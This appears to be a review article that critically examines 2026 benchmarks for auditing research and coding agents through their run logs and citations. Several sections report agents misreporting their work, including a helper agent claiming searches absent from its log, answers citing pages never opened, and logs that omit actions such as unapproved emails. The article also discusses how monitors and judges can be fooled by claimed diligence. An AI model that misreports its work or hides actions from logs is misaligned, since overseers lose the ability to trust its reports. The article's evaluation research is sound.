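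A span counts as an error if the agent introduces, relies on or finalises a judgement that is wrong, unsupported or premature, and this affects its path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrects don't count.

In one run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about the players and the referee. Its first error was picking the 2021 UK Championship final before checking whether that match fitted the clues. Looking up the frame scores was not an error, since gathering facts about a candidate is reasonable. Later the agent used the year Zhao Xintong turned professional to satisfy a clue about the losing player, although Zhao had won. The experts marked four of the run's eight spans as errors, including the last, where the agent stuck with the wrong match.

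For each run, two language models from different families first proposed errors. Two of seven experts then checked the proposals against the full log, added or removed labels, and settled disagreements. Each expert spent more than 300 hours on this work. The experts could see the correct answer, which makes errors easier to recognise but may also have led them to look harder for errors in failed runs. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed.

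The experts found at least one error in 97.3% of the runs with a wrong final answer and in 36.9% of those with a right one. They marked errors in 2.9% of the spans where agents searched for information and in 60.5% of those where agents chose between candidates. Wang and colleagues conclude that many failures come from how agents commit to what they find rather than from searching itself. That partly follows from their definition of an error, because a search can hardly count as one until the agent commits to something. If a search was too narrow, the experts may have marked the later decision as the error instead.

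### Auditing claims with DRIFT

TELBench itself contains 1,000 of these runs, all with at least one error. The auditor receives the question and the spans, without the correct answer, and must list the spans that contain errors. Wang and colleagues built an auditor called DRIFT, which uses language models in several roles:

1. **Claim Keeper:** lists the claims on which the agent's answer depends. For each one, it records where the claim first appears, where the agent starts to rely on it, and which later spans reuse it.
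2. **Support Seeker:** looks for evidence in the log and labels the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. **Specialist auditors:** recheck the doubtful claims, such as those about a person's identity or a calculation, and discard false alarms.
4. **Dependency Tracer:** marks the spans where the agent commits to an unsupported claim, reuses it or puts it in the answer. If the agent dropped the claim, its spans aren't errors.

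The table compares DRIFT with the same model reading the whole run once. F1 covers all the error spans in a run. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the auditor identified the earliest error. All figures are percentages.

| Model | F1, single reading | F1, DRIFT | First error, single reading | First error, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
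| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 19.9 |

The best auditor found the first error in less than a quarter of runs, and in 12% of the 400 runs that Wang and colleagues classed as hard. In the snooker run, most auditors without DRIFT caught only a later error, where the agent confused the winner with the loser six spans after picking the wrong match. Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that both measures improved by up to 30 percentage points, but the largest overall gain in first-error accuracy is 13.4 points.

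More computing power alone doesn't explain DRIFT's advantage. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, used almost twice as many tokens per run as DRIFT with the same Claude model, but reached an F1 of only 29.8%. However, the prompt for the single reading included an instruction to prefer a sparse set of error spans, which probably made the model miss some, so part of the difference may come from the instructions.

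### TRACE's utility score

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, object that an agent can get a high accuracy score by reaching the right answers through wasteful or unsound research. Their utility score *U* combines the answer with the way the agent reached it:

> *U* = *A* × √(*E* × *C*)

*A* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. *E* measures efficiency, and *C* measures what Chen and colleagues call cognitive quality. Because the formula multiplies *E* and *C*, a very low score on one lowers the total even if the other is high.

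Cognitive quality is the average of two scores, *C* = (*G* + *R*)/2. *G* stands for evidence grounding. For each claim in the answer, an entailment model estimates the probability that the cited evidence supports it, and *G* is the geometric mean of these probabilities. One poorly supported claim therefore lowers *G* more than it would lower an ordinary average. If nine claims had a probability of 0.95 and one had 0.01, *G* would be 0.60 and the ordinary average 0.86.

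*R* measures how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information planted in the benchmark. An agent that recovers at once scores 1, and one that takes five steps scores 0.61.

Efficiency depends on the number of steps, *T*, and their total cost, *K*:

> *E* = (1 + 0.05 ln *T*) / (1 + ln *K*)

A step counts up to 50% more against the agent if neither it nor the step before found anything new and their results were similar. Planning has no score of its own, but an agent that plans well should waste fewer steps and so have a higher *E*.

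TRACE's weakness is its definition of "new". A search result counts as new only if it resembles the correct answer more closely than every earlier result. But a page that rules out a wrong candidate may look nothing like the correct answer, and a second source that confirms the first may be no closer to the answer than the first. TRACE would count both as no progress, although careful research needs them.

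Chen and colleagues tested agents on 500 tasks of their own. (They call the full set DeepResearch-Bench, but it is unrelated to Du and colleagues' benchmark.)

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Utility | Efficiency | Evidence grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
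| AgentFounder-30B | 60.1 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 answered more questions correctly than AgentFounder but had a much lower utility score, mainly because its runs were less efficient.

These utility scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. Wrong answers score zero, so AgentFounder's average should be about 0.54, given its accuracy and other scores. The published figure is 0.81, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also don't list the cost of each kind of step. If every step cost 1, a ten-step run with no wasted effort would have an efficiency of only 0.34, so the real costs must be much lower. Until they publish these details, the ranking by utility is weak evidence about the agents.

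### MiroEval's two-way comparison

*MiroEval* (2026), from the AI company MiroMind, covers 13 deep research systems and 100 tasks, 30 of which include attached files. A language model breaks each log into steps and extracts the main findings, and GPT-5.2 judges the process.

Half of the process score is for how the system conducts its research. The judge considers how widely and deeply it searches, whether it refines its conclusions, how critically it treats its sources, and whether it avoids repetition. The other half comes from three checks:

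- **Process to report:** do the main findings of the research appear in the report?
- **Report to process:** can the judge trace the report's main conclusions back to the research?
- **Contradictions:** does the system notice and resolve conflicts between its sources?

These are some of the results for the 70 text-only tasks. All the scores are out of 100.

| System | Process score | Process to report | Report to process | Factual accuracy | Report quality |
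|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 74.7 | 87.0 | 63.3 | 81.1 | 76.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 73.1 | 83.6 | 59.0 | 83.3 | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Research | 66.0 | 81.0 | 47.1 | 69.8 | 67.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 Deep Research | 64.2 | 70.7 | 46.8 | 65.4 | 75.7 |
| Manus 1.6 Max Wide Research | 64.2 | 75.1 | 51.3 | 72.6 | 55.4 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 53.1 | 65.7 | 36.8 | 64.9 | 64.2 |

Every system did much better at including its findings in the report than at writing conclusions the judge could trace back to the log. MiroMind suggests that the untraceable material could be hallucination, reasoning that the system didn't write down, or steps missing from the log. These are very different faults. A system that reveals only part of its log will look less traceable even if it did all the work, so the score partly measures how much of the log a system reveals. MiroMind's own system, MiroThinker-H1,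 ranks first.

### Do better runs produce better reports?

MiroMind reports a correlation of 0.88 between the process score and the average of report quality and factual accuracy, and calls the process score a reliable predictor of the outcome. In the published text-only scores, the process score correlates more closely with factual accuracy (about 0.85) than with report quality (about 0.66). Kimi and Manus have the same process score, but Kimi writes much better reports and Manus is more factually accurate.

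The correlation is based on only 13 systems, and four of them, three from MiroMind and one from OpenAI, are well ahead of the rest. Without those four, the correlation on the text-only tasks falls from about 0.86 to 0.61. It also compares different systems, so it can't show whether a single system writes better reports when its runs are better conducted.

*MiroEval* measures factual accuracy by having an agent look for evidence on the web and in the attached files. It doesn't test whether the sources a report cites support the claims they are cited for. Reports with high process scores may therefore contain more true statements, but the correlation isn't evidence that their citations are good.

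In one of TRACE's own tests, agents with good process scores still lost a lot of accuracy on harder tasks. Chen and colleagues compared two unnamed agents on ordinary tasks and on harder ones that all contained misleading information. The agent with the higher recovery score (0.81) lost 21.2 percentage points of accuracy on the harder tasks, and the one with the lower score (0.65) lost 20.7.

### One false document among the records

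*DRNOISE* (2026) tests how agents cope with misleading evidence by running the same 100 tasks with and without one false document. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No genuine record names the supplier outright, so the agent has to combine supplier codes, certificates and delivery times. Two separate chains of records lead to Brindle Components. The false document, written as a short trade-publication review, states that Orison Fabrication met both conditions.

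The genuine records stay available in both versions. These are the averages of three runs, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy without false document | Accuracy with false document | Correct answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

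The last column counts only tasks that the model had answered correctly without the false document.

When the false document was present, GPT-5.4 made 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 runs instead of 45. Its ability to compare the evidence wasn't the problem, since it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly when its prompt contained all the records along with the false document.

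Telling GPT-5.4 to verify its answer and keep searching raised its accuracy from 12% to 28% in a single set of runs. Warning it that summaries might be wrong and telling it to check them against the records raised accuracy to 67%. That second instruction closely describes the trap, so it may help less with other kinds of false information.

The test is also harder than many real searches, because only the false answer is stated directly. When a document that directly stated the correct answer replaced one of the two chains, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 63%, but the model still gave the false answer to 29 of the 81 questions it had originally answered correctly.

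### Three runs that ended in the false answer

*DRNOISE* includes a close reading of three GPT-5.4 runs. The agent had answered all three questions correctly without the false document.

In the first run, the agent had to find the code name of a laboratory sample. It stopped after two searches, before finding any record that linked the experiment to a name, and incorrectly answered Silver Larch when both that name and the correct one, Blue Heron, were still possible.

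For the second question, the agent had to find a company branch that met several conditions, including having its battery storage online in June. It answered Brookmere, although one of the retrieved records listed that branch's battery as under maintenance that month. It had made four searches, half as many as in its correct run.

In the third run, the agent had to find a supplier that delivered all three of its April shipments on time. By the seventh search, it had enough records to identify Palisade Coatings as the answer. Those records also showed that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the record of the late shipment again, but the agent still answered Rook Machining.

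The agent made nine searches in this last run and only five when it got the answer right, so more searching isn't always a sign of better research. Because the three runs were hand-picked, they can't show how often each kind of failure happens.

TRACE gives all three runs a utility score of zero because their answers are wrong, so the score doesn't separate the agent that stopped too soon from the one that disregarded the evidence. MiroEval's check for contradictions comes closer to detecting the third failure, if the judge notices the conflict in a long log. TELBench's definition of an error would cover all three failures.

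### The look of diligence

A judge that reads a log may give credit for careful work that the agent only claims to have done. One TELBench question asked for the title of an essay by a historian who later gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A helper agent reported that it had searched comprehensively and found a match, Alexis Peri, but the log shows no searches by the helper. The main agent then wrote as if it had independently confirmed every clue, and did so again in its final report.

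Many of the auditors that read the run only once found no errors in it, and Wang and colleagues think they were influenced by the essay title being correct. GPT-5.4 and two of the DRIFT auditors did flag the unsupported claims. This reading of the case assumes that the log is complete. If the software had failed to record the helper's searches, an honest report would look the same as an invented one.

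None of the three benchmarks measures how much an agent could gain by sounding careful. One could test this by adding sentences such as "I checked this against a second source" to a log, without changing the agent's actions, and seeing whether its score for critical thinking rises. MiroMind replaced its GPT judge with Gemini, which raised the overall scores by 13 to 17 points but left the ranking unchanged. This is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of judge, but both models could give higher scores for the same phrases, just as different models made similar mistakes on the TREC citations.

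TRACE's efficiency score has the opposite problem: it can penalise real checking. If two agents reach the same correct answer with equally good evidence, the one that stops at the first plausible source will usually score higher than the one that looks for confirmation. Chen and colleagues suggest using the utility score as a training reward, which could teach agents to stop early. In *DRNOISE*, agents that gave false answers had often done so.

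### Written reasoning and the cause of an answer

Like VERITAS, these auditors and judges rely on written reasoning that may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model that answered from memory and then wrote plausible reasoning from the retrieved pages could pass both DRIFT and MiroEval's judge.

The paired runs in *DRNOISE* provide better evidence about causes because they don't depend on the agent's explanation. Both runs use the same question and genuine records, so a large and repeated fall in accuracy shows that the added document changed the answers. This applies to the average over many tasks, because the models' output varies from run to run and a single pair could differ by chance.

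Even with the paired runs, an auditor can't tell why the agent chose Rook Machining. The log shows that the model received the record of the late shipment twice. The model may have overlooked it, misread the times, or given more weight to the false review. If the model had written that the records confirmed Rook's punctuality, an auditor could have shown that the statement was false, but not that this mistake led to the answer.

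## Checking claims against the record of what the agent did: GroundEval and AgenticFinBench

A judge that reads an agent's run log may credit the agent with checks that it describes but did not perform. A program could instead compare the log with a list of what the agent had to check and what it was allowed to see. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes such a test for agents that answer questions from a company's internal records, such as messages, tickets and meeting transcripts.

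An agent can give the right answer using evidence it shouldn't have used. One of Flynt's examples asks whether an employee, Morgan, could have known on 5 March that the customer Acme was likely to leave, based only on what Morgan had access to by then. An agent that relies on a report dated 12 March, which lists Acme among departing customers, will answer yes. That may be correct if Morgan had seen earlier warning signs, but the agent used a document that didn't exist on 5 March. Flynt calls a correct answer reached this way "state-invalid correct".

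### Fixed rules for three kinds of question

In GroundEval, each question has a contract that a program can check. The contract lists the places the agent must look and the evidence it may use, but doesn't prescribe the order of steps. Software drafts the contract from a recorded run, and a person corrects the draft. The answer score compares the agent's answer with the known one, and the trajectory score compares the agent's log with the contract.

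| Track | Example question | What the log should show | Weight of answer / trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Did anyone write a review of escalation ESC-42? | The agent looked everywhere the review should be | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| Perspective | Could Morgan have known about Acme on 5 March? | The agent used only what Morgan could access by that date | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Counterfactual | If the escalation had ended earlier, would the review have come sooner? | The agent retrieved records of both the cause and the effect | 0.5 / 0.5 |

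In the counterfactual track, the agent must also name the correct mechanism and direction of cause and effect. Under the contract, two events count as cause and effect only if they have the right types, fall within a set period and share an identifier, such as a ticket number. This rules out links based on timing alone, but two events can share a ticket number without one causing the other. The rule works here because the company is simulated and its makers decided in advance which events cause which.

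The combined score includes a penalty for breaking access rules, where *v* is the rate of violations across the agent's tool calls:

> Combined score = (answer weight × answer score + trajectory weight × trajectory score) × (1 − *v*)²

An agent with a 25% violation rate loses 44% of its score. The same log and contract always produce the same score, whereas an LLM judge's score can vary between runs.

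### The answer that two judges accepted

One question was whether anyone had created a page involving Jamie on the company's wiki on 2 March 2026, and if not, which step had been missed. The page existed and was one of eleven items in the contract's search list, but the agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never opened it. Its answer, which cited a meeting and a different wiki page, was that Jamie hadn't created a page and that a colleague, Sam, had created the relevant one.

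Flynt gave the question and this answer to two language models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.9 and credited the agent with checking all wiki activity on that date. ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85, while GroundEval's answer score was 0.000.

This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 0.000 comes from comparing the answer with the known correct one. That doesn't require a log, so an ordinary test of answer accuracy would also have caught the error. The score based on the log was 0.273, and the combined score was 0.191. The judges had neither the log nor the correct answer. A fairer comparison would give them the log and the contract. Flynt replies that once someone has written the contract, the program can decide the matter without a judge.

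The trajectory score is also hard to interpret. Flynt reports that the agent covered none of the required search list, but its score of 0.273 is 3/11, which we'd expect if it had opened three of the eleven items.

### What the other cases add

In the perspective case, the agent had to decide whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between Jax and Morgan. The discussion was in a meeting transcript that her department couldn't open. The agent found that Patty had attended a meeting with both of them. It opened several transcripts and answered yes. GroundEval recorded seven access violations and an answer score of zero.

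Flynt explains that the agent confused attending a meeting with having permission to read transcripts. But people can know what they heard in a meeting without being able to open the transcript, so if Patty attended the discussion, the natural answer would be yes. The rule treats "could have known" as "had permission to read the record". That is a judgement by whoever wrote the contract, and a program applies it consistently whether or not it is right.

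The counterfactual case concerned a technical incident and a summary of contact with people outside the company. The agent opened the incident ticket, which listed a message thread connecting the two, but didn't open the thread. It concluded that the incident and the summary were unrelated because they dealt with different technical topics, and it received an answer score of 0.062.

In all three worked examples, the final answer was wrong. None of them therefore shows the failure that Flynt set out to detect, a correct answer reached through invalid evidence. Flynt suggests that the case studies show a common problem, but the comparison with judges rests on a single answer, and the full test has 96 questions and one model. These are the average scores:

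| Track | Questions | Answer score without records | Answer score with records | Trajectory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 39 | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 |
| Perspective | 30 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 |
| Counterfactual | 27 | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 |

The model did worse on two of the three tracks when it could search the records than when it saw only the question. Flynt doesn't explain this. Search results may have misled the model on questions it would otherwise have guessed correctly, or the questions or scoring may have a flaw. Flynt also doesn't report how many of the 96 answers were correct but broke the contract, which would be useful to know.

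### Is the claim in the log, and is it true?

GroundEval requires a known answer and a contract for every question, whereas *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference answers. It tests 18 systems on 230 requests that people had put to financial agents, such as a question about whether the chip company AMD's forecasts tend to be conservative or optimistic. Each system is a model combined with a harness, the software that runs the model, gives it tools and records what it does.

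A language model splits each answer into claims. An auditor, which is also a language model, then asks two questions about each claim:

1. **Does the log support it?** Pages, data and other tool results count, as do calculations from numbers in the log. The agent's own reasoning and plans don't.
2. **Is it true?** The auditor can use reliable material in the log. If that material is insufficient or conflicting, it searches for other sources, and it must open a source before relying on it.

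The answers give four outcomes, illustrated here with claims from several systems:

| Outcome | In the log? | True? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any verdict | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970 |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Yes | The cost of capital includes lenders' interest and investors' returns |
| Unverified | No | Unclear | Core property assets yield 5–5.5% in a high-rate environment |
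| Hallucinated | No | No | The toy company Pop Mart's shares had risen 16.6% that year |

The inflation claim is false. The agent took it from someone's reading notes on *The Intelligent Investor*, but the book gives a historical average of about 2.5% and uses 3% as an assumption about the future. The claim still counts as grounded in the audit because the error came from the notes. The Pop Mart claim conflicted with the agent's own log, which shows that the agent had retrieved a report that the shares were down 18% and a later price that implied a fall of about 17%.

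These are the results for five of the systems. The first four columns of figures are percentages of claims, and the last is the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| Model and harness | Grounded | True but ungrounded | Unverified | Hallucinated | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 83.83 | 14.78 | 1.36 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 96.54 | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.62 | 41.7 |
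| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | 85.70 | 12.18 | 1.93 | 0.20 | 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, DSH | 43.71 | 46.91 | 8.57 | 0.80 | 21.7 |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 0.96 | 70.91 | 26.00 | 2.13 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek on Pi had the highest share of grounded claims of all 18 systems, yet 42% of its answers contained a hallucination. This is partly because its answers were long, averaging 127 claims compared with 32 for GPT-6 Astra. When Zhou and colleagues deducted points for false claims, DeepSeek on Pi dropped from first to fourth in overall quality.

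A true but ungrounded claim isn't necessarily a fault. An agent doesn't need to look up what "cost of capital" means, for example. True but ungrounded claims were more common on simple questions (36% on average) than on complex ones (13% to 16%). But a reader would want to know where a figure like this quarter's revenue came from.

The hallucination rates are less precise than they appear. GPT-6 Astra's 0.03% corresponds to about two claims out of 7,380. When financial experts checked samples of the auditor's verdicts, they agreed with it 92% of the time on whether the log supported a claim, and equally often on whether the claim was true. That is about as often as the experts agreed with each other, but even a small share of mistaken verdicts could outnumber the claims classed as hallucinations. Zhou and colleagues also rechecked every claim the auditor had judged false and withdrew some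 of those verdicts, but this couldn't find false claims the auditor had missed.

The audit probably also undercounts errors inherited from sources. Across all 18 systems, it found 231 claims that were grounded but false, and its published rates imply roughly 1,300 hallucinations. But the auditor could accept a page in the log as evidence that a claim was true, and had no reason to look further unless that page seemed unreliable or conflicted with something else. A plausible mistake in a source could therefore pass both questions.

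### When part of the log is missing

Zhou and colleagues had only partial logs for two systems, Seed-2.1-pro, which scored 0.96%, and DuMate, which scored 12.21%. The auditor couldn't find any support that was recorded only in the missing parts, so Seed-2.1-pro's score doesn't mean that it invented nearly everything.

Missing logs can also raise the hallucination rate. When an agent copies a false figure from a web page, the claim counts as grounded if the log includes the page and as hallucinated if it doesn't. These two systems have the highest hallucination rates of the 18, possibly in part because of this rule.

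The harness makes a large difference even when the logs are more complete. On Pi, 86% of Claude Opus 5.5's claims were grounded, compared with 44% on DSH. It made no recorded tool calls in 6% of its answers on Pi and 33% on DSH. On a third harness, Codex CLI, 57% of its answers had no recorded calls, but only 8% lacked any grounded claim. Either the counter missed some calls or the auditor accepted support from elsewhere in the log. This makes it hard to separate how much an agent searched from how well its harness recorded the search.

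### An attempt is not a completed action

Agents also make claims about their own work, such as having run a test or checked a connection. A log entry can be genuine and still not establish the claim. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checked a connection to an outside service. The log correctly showed that the checks passed, but the software had reused saved responses without contacting the service, so the log did not establish whether the connection worked.

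AgentMonBench tests whether a monitor can spot which of a coding agent's decisions the user should review, and point to the evidence. One part uses 100 real sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor gets only the part of each session before the objection.

The reference evidence for each decision is one or two items from the log, each either a tool call with its result or a paragraph the agent wrote. Together, the items must directly support every fact in the description of the decision. If there are two, removing either must leave a fact unsupported. Under the instructions for selecting cases, a tool call without a confirmed result proves only that the agent attempted the action, so an unconfirmed command to delete a file doesn't establish that the file is gone.

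Two LLM judges grade whether the monitor's evidence is valid, direct and sufficient. A separate score measures how often the monitor cites at least one of the reference items. Given the original log, the eight models cited one in 34% to 55% of sessions. Three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest logs and 42% on the longest. Sun and colleagues also wrote software that groups each request with the actions and responses that followed. With the log organised this way, the best models reached 61%.

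Another part of AgentMonBench uses altered programs. One, for example, should count only exact matches but instead accepts answers with a similar meaning. Sun and colleagues kept only alterations that the program's existing tests failed to detect, so an agent could truthfully report that all the tests passed even though the program didn't do what its documentation described.

### One omitted message

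All these methods assume that the log includes what matters. Zhao et al. show why this can't be established from the agent's log alone. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the company, and consider two possible histories:

| | Emails sent | Approved | Agent's log | Mail gateway's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
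| History 2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |

The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the agent's log is the same in both. An auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict in both cases. Either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, records email *c*. That alone doesn't prove that nobody approved it. But if a separate server keeps a complete record of approvals and *c* isn't in it, that one email refutes the claim that no email was sent without approval. Confirming the claim requires a record that would have shown any unapproved email.

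Digital signatures and hash chains can't reveal an action that the agent never recorded. A signature shows who vouched for the entries. A hash chain links each entry to the one before, so it can reveal later changes if someone outside the company holds a copy of its state. Zhao et al. cite a preprint, *Hearsay* (2026), in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain on the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

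An outside record may not fully show what the agent did either. In another example from Zhao et al., the agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway's record lists four, all from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without recording it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Zhao et al. constructed these examples for teaching and didn't run an agent. Their proof assumes that the gateway is accurate and that the agent omits actions but never invents them.

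Missing log entries matter more for some of GroundEval's checks than for others. An incomplete log can still prove that an agent opened a required page, provided the entries are genuine, but it can't prove that the agent opened nothing forbidden. GroundEval's recording software also misses any evidence that someone put in the agent's prompt beforehand, because the agent didn't retrieve it with a tool.

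In both GroundEval and AgenticFinBench, the software around the model generally records the run, so the model can't easily leave things out. That may be enough for developers testing their own agents. But the company that runs an agent usually controls this software too, so an outsider would need a record from someone else, such as a search provider's list of the queries it received.

### Correct answers the record doesn't establish

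Even when a log includes every action, it may lack the information needed to connect its entries. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. The agents were told to list the inputs behind each action, using short labels such as "in-3". A separate table recorded which document each label stood for.

In one case, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, listing "in-3" as its basis. Yun and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which document the agent had cited, without giving it the table. Sonnet correctly named the bill. This was a sensible guess because the bill contained the account number, but nothing in the material Sonnet received established that "in-3" meant the bill. When Sonnet received the table, it gave the same answer, and this time the record supported it.

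In 28 of the 64 cases, the question couldn't be settled without the table. These are the results for Sonnet and a second model:

| Model | Table supplied | Supported answers | Correctly declined | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
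| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

(With the table, Luna also got two cases wrong in other ways.)

Supplying the missing table barely changed Sonnet's answer accuracy. Across all 64 cases, its answers matched the full record 46 times without the table and 49 times with it. But the number of answers that the supplied material justified, including correct refusals, rose from 26 to 49.

Checking one model against the other wouldn't reliably catch these guesses either, because in 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. An LLM auditor like the one in *AgenticFinBench* might also guess at what is missing from a log, although having to quote its evidence should make such guesses easier to spot.

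Sonnet guessed right 22 times out of 26, so an investigator could reasonably report such an answer as likely, but not as something the record shows. The study covers only 13 banking tasks, and Yun and colleagues removed the table themselves, so it doesn't show how often real logs lack this information. A label such as "in-3" also doesn't show that the document influenced the agent, which requires a test that changes the source.

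Keeping the table isn't always enough, since each model still gave an unjustified answer in 15 of the 64 cases when it had both the table and the original labels. Because the questions required only exact matches, a simple program that matched text and looked up labels got all 64 cases right with the table. It also got all 64 right without the table, where the correct response to the 28 cases that needed it was to decline to answer.

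## One answer under each metric, and the conduct left untested

The published scores come from different questions, systems and judges, which makes it hard to see how the scoring rules themselves differ. Applying the rules to a single answer makes the differences clearer. Suppose someone asks an agent by what percentage a company's revenue rose in 2025. The correct answer is 30%, and the agent replies in four sentences. (The company, the pages and the log are invented.)

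| | Sentence | Cited pages | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue in 2024 was $40 million. | A | A gives this figure |
| 2 | Revenue in 2025 was $52 million. | B, C | B gives this figure; C is irrelevant |
| 3 | An acquisition caused the growth. | D | D reports the acquisition but not its effect on revenue |
| 4 | Revenue rose by 30%. | None | |

According to its log, the agent ran two searches and opened A, C and D. One search returned B's address, but the agent never opened the page. The $52 million figure does not appear in anything the agent read. The model may have learned it in training or guessed.

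### Scoring the finished answer

A program that checks only the final figure gives the agent full marks, because 52/40 = 1.3.

Now suppose the dataset's makers marked A and B as gold evidence. The agent cited four pages, including both of these, so its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/2:

> Evidence F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

HotpotQA's joint F1 would also be 0.67, since the short answer is perfect. BrowseComp-Plus would give the same citation precision and recall, and would count B as found because a search returned it. CiteVQA's main score would be 1 if the agent drew its boxes correctly, because that score doesn't penalise extra citations.

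ALCE, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, doesn't need gold evidence. Under its entailment model, the cited pages should count as supporting sentences 1 and 2 but not sentence 3. Sentence 4 has no citation. The citations to pages A and B count as precise. The citation to C doesn't, because B supports the sentence without it, and the citation to D doesn't, because the sentence citing it isn't fully supported.

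> Citation recall = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5
>
> Citation precision = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

In the TREC evaluation that Thakur and colleagues describe, assessors judge only the first citation in each sentence. A and B give full support, and D gives partial support because the acquisition did happen.

> Weighted precision = (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83
>
> Weighted recall = (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.63

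Nobody judges C, because the agent listed it second. If the agent had listed C before B, precision would have fallen to 0.50 and recall to 0.38, even though the sentence cited the same two pages.

FACT, the citation check that Du and colleagues use, pairs each statement with each page it cites, which gives four pairs here. If the judge decides that D doesn't support sentence 3, citation accuracy is 2/4, with two effective citations. If a more lenient judge accepts D, accuracy is 3/4, with three effective citations. FACT doesn't score sentence 4 in either case. FACTS Grounding would fail the whole answer because of sentence 3 if A, B, C and D were all in the document it supplied.

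None of these scores gives extra weight to the sentence that answers the question, which here is the one without a citation. Wallat and colleagues give a real example. When asked how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*, a model attached citations to the word "novel" and to the title, which was already in the question, but not to its answer, "three months". Many such low-value citations can distort an average.

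### The cost of an honest omission

All of these scores would be the same if the agent had opened B and copied the figure. But they would change if the agent had been open about not having a source. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. This is what happens if the agent removes both citations from sentence 2:

| Score | Original answer | No citations in sentence 2 |
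|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| ALCE recall | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ALCE precision | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TREC weighted precision | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| TREC weighted recall | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| FACT citation accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FACT effective citations | 2 | 1 |

None of the scores improves, and five fall. A developer who tuned an agent on these metrics would therefore reward it for attaching a plausible page to a figure it already had. The citation to B is still useful to a reader, who can open the page and confirm the figure. The scores measure that usefulness correctly, but they don't measure how the agent got the figure.

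### Scoring the log

Sentence 2 fails a check of the log because the agent never opened B and no other text it read contains the figure. This failure also affects sentence 4, because the 30% depends on the $52 million.

*AgenticFinBench* would classify sentence 1 as grounded and sentences 2 and 4 as verified but ungrounded. Sentence 3 would probably be unverified, unless the auditor found outside evidence about what caused the growth. Hirsch and colleagues compare each sentence with what the agent received, so they would call sentence 2 a hallucination even though it is true and B supports it. TELBench would count the part of the run where the agent settled on $52 million as an error.

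A contract like the ones in GroundEval could list A and B as required pages, and a program would find that the agent had opened only one of them. *MiroEval* would leave more to its judge. Its factual check labels each statement right, wrong, conflicting or unknown, and would probably label the third statement unknown and the other three right. Its process judge should also notice that the conclusion can't be traced to the log, but only if it spots the missing figure.

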